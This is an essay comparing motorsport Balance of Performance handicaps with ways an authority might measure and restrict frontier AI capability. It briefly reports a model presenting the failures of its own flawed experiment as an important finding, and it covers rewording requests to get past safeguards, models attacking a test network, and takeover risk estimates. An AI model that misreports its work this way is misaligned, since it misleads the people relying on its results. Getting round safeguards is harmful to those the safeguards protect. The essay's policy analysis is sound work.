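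Time horizons give stranger results if every added minute counts as the same amount of progress. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes and Opus 4.6 added 426, so that one upgrade would count for more than all the AI progress before it. Counting doublings instead of minutes avoids this result and turns a steep curve into something like the ECI's steady line. But the data can't show which way of counting is right.

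A model's time horizon can even fall when the model does better on the tasks. Opus 4.6 failed some of METR's short tasks, and changing those failures to successes lowers its time horizon by about 25%. This happens because a single curve is fitted to both short and long tasks. When the model succeeds at all the short ones, the best fit is a steeper curve, which falls to 50% at a shorter task length. A developer that fixed its model's careless mistakes could therefore receive a lighter handicap.

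The argument is a bigger problem for a parity rule than for a ceiling. To enforce a ceiling, an authority only has to know whether a model is above or below a certain level, which depends only on order. If it enforces a parity rule that tolerates some gap, it has to know how big the gap is.

The best reply is that BoP can work without an interval scale. If two scales rank all models in the same order, any models that are level on one are also level on the other. So even if Lewis's argument is right, the authority could still aim for full convergence, though it could not use the 0.4% window. It could also proceed by trial and error, as racing does with its rolling BoP. For models that are close together, most sensible scales will give similar results, because a short piece of a smooth curve is almost straight.

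Lewis offers a hopeful comparison with early thermometers, which disagreed because mercury and alcohol expand differently. Scientists developed a real scale of temperature by improving theory and instruments together. He doubts that AI will be as easy, since it has few fixed points like freezing and boiling and there may not be much time. But an authority would not need to wait for a finished theory, just as users of early thermometers did not.

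This argument is a convincing defence of measuring which of two similar models is ahead, but it is less useful for setting a handicap in advance. Trial and error is a poor method when an error could be catastrophic. The argument also depends on the ranking being right.

### Equal on the index, 17 points apart at work

Epoch has tested that ranking by giving models some of its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Staff graded the models' work against a list of what they would expect from a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over. In October 2026 the leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

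That is still a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. GPT-6 Astra then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a graph too cluttered to read easily.

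In November Epoch tested the next versions. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the standard for employees. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index. Like the Toyota at Austin, it had a good overall score but a weakness that showed up only in use.

An authority that relied on the index would have handicapped neither developer, while one that relied on the work test would have handicapped Anthropic. The two measures had also disagreed in October, when OpenAI's model was two points ahead on the index but level on the work test. Each developer would have good reason to argue for whichever measure made its model look weaker.

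It isn't obvious which measure the authority should rely on. The work test is closer to what an employer would pay for, but it covers a handful of task types at one organisation, and some of the 17 points may reflect Epoch's taste in graphics or research plans. The scores also depend on which tasks remain in the test. Before the October results, Epoch removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt. Dropping tasks that models have mastered makes sense for finding out what AI still can't do, but it will hold the average down while the models improve.

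Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier requirements first, so 65% also doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to doing the job. This is Lewis's problem in a more practical setting.

### A jump on the UK's cyber range

If capabilities grew smoothly, an authority could live with rough measurements and correct them as it went along. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has found a case where they did not appear to. Its test was a cyber range, a simulated computer network for a model to attack. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports these results for its hardest range so far:

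| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The run counts, times and costs come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The institute spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps. Earlier ranges had contained a deliberate weakness for the model to find, but this one had none. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

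The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The result doesn't show that a customer could use the public version to break into a real company. Switching off the safeguards is still reasonable in a test of capability, because people may find ways around them. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, the error doesn't explain why the newer models did so much better.

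GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra are only 4 points apart on the ECI, which is about three or four months of progress at the rate Ho and colleagues measured. But just one of them broke into the network, and it did so on every attempt.

A gradual improvement can produce a jump like this if a task has many steps and one mistake ruins it. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time will complete the attack in about 4% of attempts. At 99% per step it will succeed 74% of the time, and at 99.9%, 97% of the time. This example is too simple, because real attackers can often recover from a mistake, but it shows how the last few percentage points of reliability can matter more than all the earlier ones.

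Results from the security company Irregular support the idea that the underlying change was more gradual. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compares the same two models on a set of tasks involving real software and hardware:

| Difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

On another of its tests, which requires a complete attack from planning to recovery from setbacks, the average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. These are big improvements, but Sol could clearly do some of the work, and Astra still failed a good deal of it. Sol also did slightly better on hard tasks than on easy ones, which is a little odd. Perhaps the difficulty labels are unreliable or each group had few tasks.

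BoP would cope badly with a jump in capability, because it relies on small corrections from one race to the next. Before GPT-6 Astra, an authority using the cyber range would have seen a success rate of zero, with no sign of how close the models were to succeeding. The first score above zero was 100%. Racing's rule of treating a new car as equal to the best car so far would not have helped. If GPT-5.6 Sol had been the best model so far, the authority would have assumed that GPT-6 Astra would fail too.

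An authority could get earlier warning by recording how far each attack progressed before it failed, and by using several ranges of increasing difficulty. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. That was a useful warning, but less than eight months later the institute reported that models had beaten its hardest range.

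Time and cost are more informative than success rates once a model always succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra was nearly three times as fast as GPT-6 Astra and cost well under half as much. Hours and dollars have a true zero, so they are about as close to lap times as AI testing gets. But GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes, about a third of its median time. A 0.4% window would be less than four minutes wide, far smaller than the variation between runs of the same model.

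### A separate limit for each dangerous ability

Just as the FIA and ACO calculate new handicaps for each circuit, an authority could set separate limits for hacking, AI research and help with biological weapons, and leave other abilities unrestricted.

The scores of current models show why this could matter. Epoch also calculates indices for particular fields, scaled so that a mathematics score of 170 means a model does as well on mathematics benchmarks as expected of a model with a general ECI of 170. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra set a record with that score. In software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1's 167. A handicap based on the general index would have fallen on OpenAI, even though Anthropic's model was better at software engineering, which is probably the more relevant ability if the fear is that models will speed up AI research.

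A general index could also make a model built for hacking look harmless. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may receive a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. Epoch's cyber index would be more likely to detect hacking ability, because it includes many benchmarks that the general index leaves out and can score models that have no general ECI.

Separate limits fit Lewis's advice to argue about specific questions where possible instead of AI capability as a whole. For example, an authority can directly test whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. OpenAI already uses a limit of this type, a "Critical" threshold for cyber capability. The institute believes its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet that threshold.

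The comparison with circuits is flawed in one important way, because a car races on one track at a time, which the organisers know months ahead, while customers use a model for many kinds of tasks at once. All the model's limits would therefore have to hold simultaneously. The abilities also overlap. Finding a flaw in a program is part of both defending and attacking it, so a limit strict enough to prevent attacks might make the model worse at ordinary programming.

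Each separate measurement would also rest on less evidence. Epoch will calculate a field-specific index from as few as two benchmarks on which the model scores between 5% and 95%. And an authority can set limits only for dangers it has thought of, whereas a rise in a general index might prompt it to look for others.

Even so, separate limits seem better for an authority concerned with risk. It could use the general index to decide which models to test and the specific tests to decide what to restrict. Those restrictions would work better as ceilings than as parity rules, because making three developers' models equally good at breaking into a network doesn't make the network safer. The authority would also need to set each ceiling well below the dangerous level, since the next model might go from failing every attempt to succeeding at all of them.

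## Choosing the handicap: what could serve as ballast for AI

An authority that had decided which AI abilities to restrict would still need a way to restrict them. Racing organisers rely mainly on weight and power. Weight is the simpler of the two, since mechanics can bolt metal plates to a car and it immediately becomes slower.

A common rule of thumb in Formula 1 is that an extra 10 kg adds about 0.3 seconds a lap. Simple mechanics gives a similar figure for a Hypercar. If a car accelerates from rest at constant power, ignoring air resistance, the time it takes to cover a given distance rises with the cube root of its weight. Adding 10 kg to a 1,050 kg car makes it 0.95% heavier, which adds about 0.3% to that time, or just under 0.3 seconds over a 90-second lap. The real effect is probably a little smaller, because drag matters more than weight at high speed. But 10 kg would probably still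 move a car from the middle of the organisers' 2024 window to outside it, and the organisers can adjust weight one kilogram at a time.

Ballast makes a good handicap because it acts at once, its effect is fairly predictable, and it is easy to remove. The organisers can still get the total wrong. Engineers know quite well what a few kilograms do, so when Cadillac finished first and second at São Paulo in 2025, the most likely cause was old data about the car's pace. An AI authority would have the same trouble with old data, and it would also have to find a handicap with those three properties.

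### Limits on a model in use

The obvious candidates are limits on a finished model while it runs on its developer's own computers:

| Limit | Does it act at once? | Is its effect predictable? | Is it easy to remove? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller inference budget | Yes | Only roughly, and it varies by task | Yes |
| Fewer tools | Yes | Poorly, because customers can add their own | Yes |
| Refusal filters | Yes, once built | Fairly for ordinary users, poorly for determined ones | Yes |
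| Routing to a weaker model | Yes, once built | Fairly, for the requests it catches | Yes |
| Removal of knowledge | No | Poorly | Yes, if the developer keeps the original |
| Restricted release | Yes, for a new model | Well for people without access | Yes |

Most of these handicaps are software settings that the developer controls, so it can impose or lift them quickly, but it is hard to know how much difference they will make.

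An inference budget is the closest to ballast because an authority could apply it in any amount. Suppose, with invented figures, that one developer's model leads its rival's by 5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and that each tenfold rise in inference compute adds k points to a model's score. To remove the lead, the authority would have to divide the leader's budget by

10^(5/k)

The last column below shows what would happen if the authority believed k was 5 and ordered a tenfold cut.

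| True value of k | Cut needed to remove the lead | Leader's position after a tenfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | About 3 times | 5 points behind |
| 5 | 10 times | Level |
| 2.5 | 100 times | 2.5 points ahead |

An uncertain slope therefore makes the handicap very uncertain. An authority that knew only that k was between 2.5 and 10 would be like a race organiser who didn't know whether a car needed 10 kg of ballast or 300 kg.

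The authority could reduce the uncertainty by testing each model at several budgets before setting a limit. But k varies by task. Extra reasoning can help a lot with a hard mathematics problem and hardly at all with a fact the model never learned. A budget that brought two models level on the index could therefore leave one well ahead in mathematics and the other in something else. Outside software can also change the slope, as Poetiq's did for Gemini 3 Pro.

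A budget meant to block one dangerous ability would also go out of date quickly. On the UK's hardest cyber range, the median cost of a successful attack was $429 for GPT-6 Astra and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. A limit of $200 per attack would have stopped at least half of the first model's successful runs but no more than half of the second's. The authority would have to lower the limit with each new model, and every cut would also affect customers doing harmless work.

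### Tools, filters and weaker substitutes

An authority could instead order a developer to disconnect certain tools. Google's Big Sleep needed a code browser and a debugger to find a software flaw. Disconnecting tools can greatly limit a model inside the developer's own products, where a model without a network connection can't attack a network. But a customer who buys access to the model can get around the restriction by writing a program that carries out the commands it produces.

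Refusal filters are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. They suit an authority that wants to restrict help with hacking or biological weapons and leave everything else alone. They do little for parity, because a model whose dangerous answers are blocked may be just as good as before at mathematics or AI research.

Anthropic tried a variation with Claude Fable 5, which it released for general use on 9 June 2026. Its announcement, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, described safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The user still gets an answer, unlike with a refusal. The effect is also more predictable than that of cutting an inference budget, because an authority that had already tested the weaker model would know roughly how capable the system was on any request the safeguards caught.

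The safeguards will miss some requests, and attackers can reword a blocked request and try again. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the safeguards catch 95% of attempts to get help with an attack, and that each rewording has an independent chance of getting through. Someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one through. Stricter safeguards would catch more attackers but also send more security engineers to the weaker model, because the two groups ask many of the same questions.

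Removing knowledge from the model is a more drastic option. A developer can leave dangerous material out of the training data, but only before pre-training, so this doesn't help with an existing model. It can also train a finished model to forget a subject, which is called unlearning. Unlearning takes time and may damage related knowledge, and further fine-tuning can sometimes bring the forgotten material back.

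Unlearning has one advantage over the other limits because it changes the model's parameters. A developer that publishes those parameters loses control of budgets, filters and routing, but every copy it releases has the same gap in its knowledge. Unlearning may therefore be the only ballast an authority could attach to an open-weight model, though some users would manage to remove it.

### Restricting who can use a model

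Anthropic took a simpler approach with Claude Mythos Preview. In April 2026 it gave the model only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the model had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the practical gain in finding software flaws was unclear, though there was a real jump in the ability to exploit them, about seven months ahead of the trend.

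Restricted release passes the three tests quite well. It took effect as soon as the model existed, people without access got nothing from the model, and Anthropic could add users whenever it chose. But it only delayed public access to this class of model. Fable 5, which belongs to the same class, reached the public about two months later, with the safeguards described above.

*‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. These restrictions may be the closest thing so far to a capability handicap, because they fell first on one leading company and then on another. They also show that a government can impose such a limit and lift it within a month.

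Amodei wants the government to have a narrower power to block models or reverse their release. The power would apply only to unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and would include protections against political favouritism.

Limits on use don't make the developer's internal model less capable, and the company can use the idle chips for research, whereas a racing team can't turn ballast into a faster engine. An authority that relied on these limits would probably need to limit development as well.

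### Formula 1's sliding scale

Formula 1 restricts development directly instead of balancing the cars. Since 2021, the FIA has given more successful teams less time to test their aerodynamics. The Race's *The aero restrictions each F1 team will face in 2026* explains that the allowances change twice a year, based on the championship standings.

The champion gets 70% of the standard aerodynamic testing allowance. GPFans' *F1 give Lewis Hamilton and Ferrari key ADVANTAGE over title rivals* gives this as 224 wind-tunnel runs and 56 hours with the wind on in each of the year's six testing periods. Each lower place in the standings adds 5 percentage points, up to 115%, or 368 runs, for the team in tenth. A new team also gets 115%. The scale also covers computer simulations of airflow, so a leading team can't get around the limit by moving its work out of the tunnel.

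For the first half of 2026, McLaren was allowed 70% of the baseline wind tunnel time, Mercedes 75%, Red Bull 80%, Ferrari 85%, and Alpine, which had finished last, 115%, according to GPblog's *2026 wind tunnel allocation time*. The mid-season standings then set the allowances for the second half. Mercedes won the 2026 title, so it will start 2027 on 70%.

A team's allowance can change substantially within a season. Aston Martin began 2023 with 100% because it had finished seventh the year before, but it was third by the end of June, and its allowance fell to 80%. RacingNews365 reports that McLaren's team principal, Andrea Stella, praised the rule for helping to even out the field.

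The handicap is gentle, however. McLaren started 2025 with the smallest allowance because it was the reigning champion, yet it won the championship again with several races to spare. The FIA also introduced a budget cap in 2021 and has since changed the design rules, so it is hard to tell how much effect the sliding scale has had by itself.

The scale does poorly on two of the tests. Its effect is delayed, because fewer tunnel runs in March mean a slightly worse car months later. The effect is also hard to predict, since one good idea may be worth more than a hundred runs. The FIA can easily restore a team's allowance, but the team still has to race the car it designed with fewer runs.

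An AI authority could copy this by giving the leading developer less compute for training. The equation that Ho and colleagues fitted to benchmark scores gives a rough estimate of the effect. With Formula 1's percentages, the leader would have 70 units of training compute for every 75 that its nearest rival had. That would lower the capability of the leader's model by 0.168 × ln(75/70), or about 0.012. The best models gain 0.55 a year, so the handicap would set the leader back about eight days. Even the difference between first and last, 70% against 115%, would amount to only about eight weeks of progress.

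The authority would have to cut the leader's training compute to about a third to remove a 5-point lead on the current index. These figures leave out the compute developers use for experiments, which also affects how fast they improve their methods. But they suggest that a scale as mild as Formula 1's would do little in AI, because developers can release a new model before a small handicap has had much effect.

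Compute affects capability fairly predictably. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) compared models of different sizes within two open-weight families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The logarithm of a model's time horizon rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of its training compute, at about the same rate in both families. In the paper's theoretical model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of the time horizon. An organiser would want to know this sort of relationship before setting a handicap, although the families tested are now old.

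### The AI Futures Project's four options

In August 2026, shortly after the Pacing the Frontier statement, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow the development of frontier models. The group would introduce them roughly in order, starting with the simplest, but would use only one of the middle two.

The simplest handicap is a temporary pause. Companies would have to stop improving their frontier models, including internal ones, and the government could enforce this by making them use all their compute to serve outside customers. A pause would take effect almost immediately, though companies could prepare for it by generating training data, and their engineers could keep finding more efficient ways to run existing models.

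Ending a pause is riskier than removing ballast. A car without its ballast returns to its old speed, but a developer coming out of a pause may have more chips, more data and a backlog of untested ideas. The group worries about this most in the case of a long international agreement, because if the agreement collapsed, a large stock of compute previously unused for research could cause very fast progress.

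Another option is to set minimum shares of compute, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for improving capabilities. The group assumes that the safety research would also improve capabilities, by as much as giving capability research another 5% of compute.

Safety research and capability research are often hard to tell apart, so companies would have to publish the results and most of the code from the safety share. A company that used this share to improve its models would be fully funding work that benefited its competitors. The group would start the share at about 5%, low enough that companies would do little harm if they misused all of it, and raise it once the arrangement seemed to work.

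Serving customers could also become a disguised form of research. An outside firm could use the model to generate training data and sell it back to the developer. Developers would therefore have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on their customers' data.

The government might use something like Epoch's index, plus some private benchmarks, to decide when to adjust the shares. This resembles rolling BoP, except that it holds the whole field to a desired pace instead of balancing competitors against one another. Every company would face the same percentages, but 5% of a large stock of chips is much more than 5% of a small one, so the biggest developer would keep its advantage.

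The source of the compute for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds that new capabilities are delayed if this compute is taken from capability research, but not if it is taken from customers. Without the 70% minimum, a safety minimum might therefore not slow companies down, because they could meet it by serving fewer customers.

Reducing risk may not require slowing down, however. In Gan's main scenario, safety research done mostly early, with compute taken from customers, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. That is within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capability research. The result depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. But if the result is even roughly right, a regulator could reduce risk substantially with a measure that wouldn't work as ballast.

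The third option is the nine-month lag on models used for AI research, ideally with exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety work. Compared with minimum shares, the lag would allow faster progress at first and slower progress later, when models were more capable. It would have the most effect if AI was dramatically speeding up research, so people who doubt this will happen should expect the lag to have little effect.

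A lag might also make competition more even without singling out any developer. If developers sold each model within nine months of training it, rivals could in principle buy access to the most capable model that anyone was allowed to use for research. The leader would no longer benefit from a research assistant that nobody else had. But the leader might refuse to sell to its competitors.

The last option is to limit risk directly. Independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate the danger from each company's operations, and the government would require the company to keep it below a threshold. Of the four options, this is the closest to BoP's focus on outcomes over design, since a company could meet the limit by using safer methods, monitoring its models better or slowing down. The same threshold could severely restrict one company and not affect another.

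The AI Futures Project uses a limit of 1% a month for each of three companies as an example of how the risk of an irreversible AI takeover might be reduced from 75% to about 40%. If the risks are independent, three companies at that limit would reach a total risk of 40% after 17 months and 66% after three years, so the monthly limit would have to be stricter if the dangerous period lasted longer.

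A risk estimate of 1% is also much less reliable than a lap time or a chip count. The group acknowledges that companies would press the assessors for lower figures, and that a hostile government could abuse the system more easily than it could abuse equal compute shares. In August, the group still considered a risk limit the best option in principle. By December, it preferred limits on research compute for the time being, as Lifland (2026) explains in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*.

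### How much time the limits might buy

The group made its compute proposal more specific in November. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, suggest capping the share of compute that companies use for capability research. In their illustration, that share falls from 64% to 19%, and the share for serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would cause a delay of about a year in the intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress driven by AI doing AI research. They don't expect the delay alone to prevent an AI takeover, and they would use the year to set up something more lasting.

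*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a shorter version of the lag for future legislation. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days after training a significantly more capable model before using it to improve later models, and an agency could extend the period. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait in the meantime.

Lifland estimated what these waits would achieve if companies kept to them throughout the period of rapid progress. Gould and Bostock (2026) ran a similar calculation of the delay to artificial superintelligence (ASI) in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

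| Limit | Forecast by | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Lifland | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, and 4 weeks to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 37 days to superintelligence |
| 60-day wait | Gould and Bostock | 126 days to superintelligence |
| 60–90-day wait | Lifland | About 2 months to full automation of AI research, and 3.5–5 months to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
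| 15% cap on capability research | Larsen and Dean | About a year to the intelligence explosion |

The two sets of waiting-period estimates agree well, but both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. Lifland also stresses that the 60–90-day figures are medians of very wide ranges.

In these forecasts, a wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because it applies to each new model in turn. The gain is still modest because, as Gould and Bostock explain, researchers would keep using the best model already allowed, which would be only slightly worse than the new one. In their 60-day case, each day of waiting per model delays superintelligence by about 2.1 days. If that ratio held for longer waits, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months per model, and one year is the lower end of the "extra year or two" that Amodei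 hoped pacing might provide.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) rates caps on research compute as about equal to deployment lags or slightly better. A cap slows progress immediately, while a lag has longer-term benefits, and the post describes using both as ideal.

For BoP, a waiting period looks better. The authority could announce it before a model finished training, and it would take effect the day training ended. To remove it, the authority would only have to let the company start using the finished model. The authority could also set a different wait for each developer, much as Formula 1 varies wind-tunnel time by team. The leader might wait 90 days, perhaps, and a developer well behind 30. Its effect would be less predictable than ballast's, but the authority could adjust the wait as it learned.

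### Chip controls and a voluntary delay

Two limits on AI development are already in place, though neither works quite like BoP. One is US control of chip exports. Since October 2022, exporters have needed a licence to sell China AI chips above certain performance thresholds, and the US government has both tightened and relaxed the rules since. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei would like to go further and supports three bills, Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

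Export controls do the opposite of BoP. They handicap developers that are behind, as if a race organiser added weight to the slower cars to protect the leader. They also depend on a company's country, regardless of what its models can do.

The controls act slowly, because Chinese companies keep the chips they already have and fall behind only as others buy newer ones. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the US advantage in AI compute at about nine to one. In Ho and colleagues' equation, nine times as much training compute adds 0.168 × ln 9, or 0.37, equivalent to about eight months of progress.

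That is close to other estimates of the American lead. The AI Futures Project puts it at 4 to 8 months, and Amodei thinks US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead. The agreement may be partly luck, since a country's total compute isn't the same as the compute behind its best model. Chinese developers also learn from American ones. The AI Futures Project thinks much of their progress comes from distilling US models and using methods discovered in the US. The controls didn't cause the whole difference in compute, either.

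The handicap may also become heavier with time. Parrack argues that as AI improves, a country with more chips can run more AI researchers and more experiments, so its advantage in compute increasingly becomes an advantage in speed. The US could lift the handicap within weeks by allowing sales again, but it couldn't take back the chips it had sold if it changed its mind, and any Chinese chip industry that had grown up under the controls would remain.

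Anthropic has placed the other limit on itself. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would start pre-training its next model in January instead of November, a delay of six weeks or more, to improve its security and alignment first. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic is moving more than 100 technical employees from training and inference to projects that include alignment. Customers can still use its existing models.

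*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the pause "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Lifland reports that the pause delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days in the AI Futures Project's model, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The effect is small because the company's other research continues during the pause, so the next training run can start with better methods.

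Both assessments could be right. Losing six weeks could drop Anthropic from the front, which would matter a great deal under a parity rule, but it does much less to delay the date when somebody builds a dangerous system, particularly if competitors keep going.

The 14-day wait would probably achieve more if Anthropic kept it up, but critics consider it far too short. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, likens it to slowing from 90 km/h to 85 while driving in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. He supposes there might be six more generations of Claude between the start of rapid self-improvement and extremely capable AI. Six 14-day waits would total 12 weeks, and the true delay would be shorter because research would continue during each wait.

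Anthropic can also change or drop these limits at any time. In September, after earlier slowdowns at AI companies, Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who cofounded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". One company's voluntary six-week delay gives its rivals little reason to slow down, since they can't be sure the company will delay again next time.

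## Detecting competitors who hide their performance

An authority would have to base any handicap on measurements that competitors could influence. If a good result brings a penalty, competitors have a reason to hide their speed before the event that matters most to them, a practice known in racing as sandbagging. A team that cares most about Le Mans can hold back at Spa a month earlier, accept a poor result and hope to be allowed a lighter car in June.

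### The ratchet effect

Economists found the same problem in planned economies, where planners used a factory's output in one year to set its target for the next. Managers who produced more earned more now but faced a harder target later, so they had a reason to produce less than they could. Economists call this the ratchet effect, and *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) analyses the choice it creates for managers.

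Suppose, with invented figures, that a car is a second a lap faster than its rivals, and that using this speed is worth 10 units to its manufacturer at Spa and 30 at Le Mans. After Spa, the organisers cancel part of any advantage they saw there. A manufacturer that hides its speed at Spa gains nothing in that race but keeps the full 30 at Le Mans.

| Share of the advantage cancelled | Value of showing full speed | Value of hiding it | Better choice |
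|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 + 30 = 40 | 30 | Show |
| 20% | 10 + 24 = 34 | 30 | Show |
| One third | 10 + 20 = 30 | 30 | Either |
| 50% | 10 + 15 = 25 | 30 | Hide |
| 100% | 10 + 0 = 10 | 30 | Hide |

Hiding pays whenever

share cancelled × (value of the later event / value of the earlier one) > 1

Full convergence, the organisers' target in 2025, therefore creates the strongest incentive to sandbag. The incentive also grows with the importance of the later event. If an AI developer believed that its next model would be worth ten times as much as its current one, it would gain from hiding its performance as soon as the authority cancelled more than a tenth of its lead.

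The table suggests that promising not to adjust anything would be an easy remedy. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies what happens when a planner can't make that promise. In its two-period model, a firm knows whether its productivity is high or low, but the planner has to infer it from the first period's output. Because the planner will then use what it has learned, a productive firm may imitate an unproductive one. The planner can respond by paying an unusually generous bonus for first-period output, so that the productive firm reveals its productivity. In the racing example, a manufacturer would show its speed even under full cancellation if doing so at Spa were worth more than 30.

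### The promise of 2023

The WEC tried making the promise in 2023. According to Motor Sport's *Sandbagging is back* (2023), the organisers and manufacturers negotiated new guidelines in reputedly eight technical working groups. The organisers would use simulation to work out each car's potential, then leave the handicaps almost unchanged from the first race in March until after Le Mans in June, so nobody could gain a lighter car by going slowly at Spa. During that period they could adjust only the balance between LMH and LMDh cars, unless every manufacturer agreed to more.

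Toyota won the first three races. A few days before the Le Mans test day, the organisers added 37 kg to its car, 24 kg to Ferrari's, 11 kg to Cadillac's and 3 kg to Porsche's, without seeking the manufacturers' agreement. In a joint statement, the FIA (2023) and the ACO called this a "correction" and said the differences between LMH cars had been "greater than initially anticipated".

Pascal Vasselon, Toyota's technical director, said in Autosport's *Toyota* (2023) that the old principle had discouraged sandbagging because there was no adjustment to influence, and he worried that changes like this one "create an incentive" for it. He was hardly neutral, as his car had received the most weight, but his argument is essentially the one Freixas and colleagues had made 40 years earlier. Once the organisers had used what they learned from the early races, teams had to assume that the organisers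 might do so again.

The correction did produce a good race. Ferrari narrowly beat Toyota, and all five big manufacturers led at some point. Autosport's *Did Le Mans Balance of Performance change create an end that justified* (2023), an opinion column, said the technical departments had got the new weights "pretty much spot on", but argued that the precedent was too dangerous to justify the change.

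The column also explains why the organisers needed a correction. Simulation estimates what a car could do, and Toyota's car, in its third season and already upgraded twice, was much closer to its potential than the new cars were to theirs. Simulation was hard to cheat but misjudged how the cars would compare on track. In 2024 the organisers went back to using race data, which again gave teams an incentive to sandbag.

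An AI authority would find such a promise even harder to keep. If a model turned out to be far more dangerous than expected, the authority could hardly ignore the danger for three months to protect its reputation for consistency.

### A separate calculation for Le Mans

The organisers have since tried to protect Le Mans by leaving recent lap times out of its handicaps. In 2025 Ferrari won all three races before Le Mans, yet Autosport (2025) reports that its car went from 1,057 kg and 489 kW at Spa to 1,042 kg and 515 kW at Le Mans, which gave it 6.8% more power for its weight, at least below 250 km/h. So Ferrari would have gained nothing at Le Mans by losing at Spa.

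But this leaves the organisers without their main way of correcting mistakes in the design data. Several manufacturers told The Race that wind-tunnel readings can change considerably from day to day with temperature and pressure (*WEC's bold 2026 plan could actually work*, 2025). The organisers had planned to run the same reference car before each Hypercar's test and correct for any drift, but for unknown reasons they didn't. They also have only one attempt a year. Watkins (2025) notes in *Le Mans* that under the guidelines they shouldn't change the handicaps between the test day and the race.

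In 2026 the organisers also tried secrecy. With two races to go, Famin refused to say how they would calculate the handicaps for Le Mans. "We want to limit the risks of sandbagging in Imola and ..." he told Kilbey.

Whether silence helps depends on what the organisers are keeping secret. If they planned to count Imola and Spa, silence would make sandbagging a gamble. In the example above, suppose a manufacturer thought there was a one-in-four chance that the organisers would count Spa and cancel its whole advantage. Showing its speed would be worth 10 + 22.5 = 32.5, against 30 for hiding it, so it would race properly.

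But if Imola and Spa were not going to count, the organisers could have entirely removed the incentive to hide performance there by saying so. Silence would only have left teams unsure whether the races counted. The best argument for silence in that case is that, after 2023, teams might not have believed an announcement.

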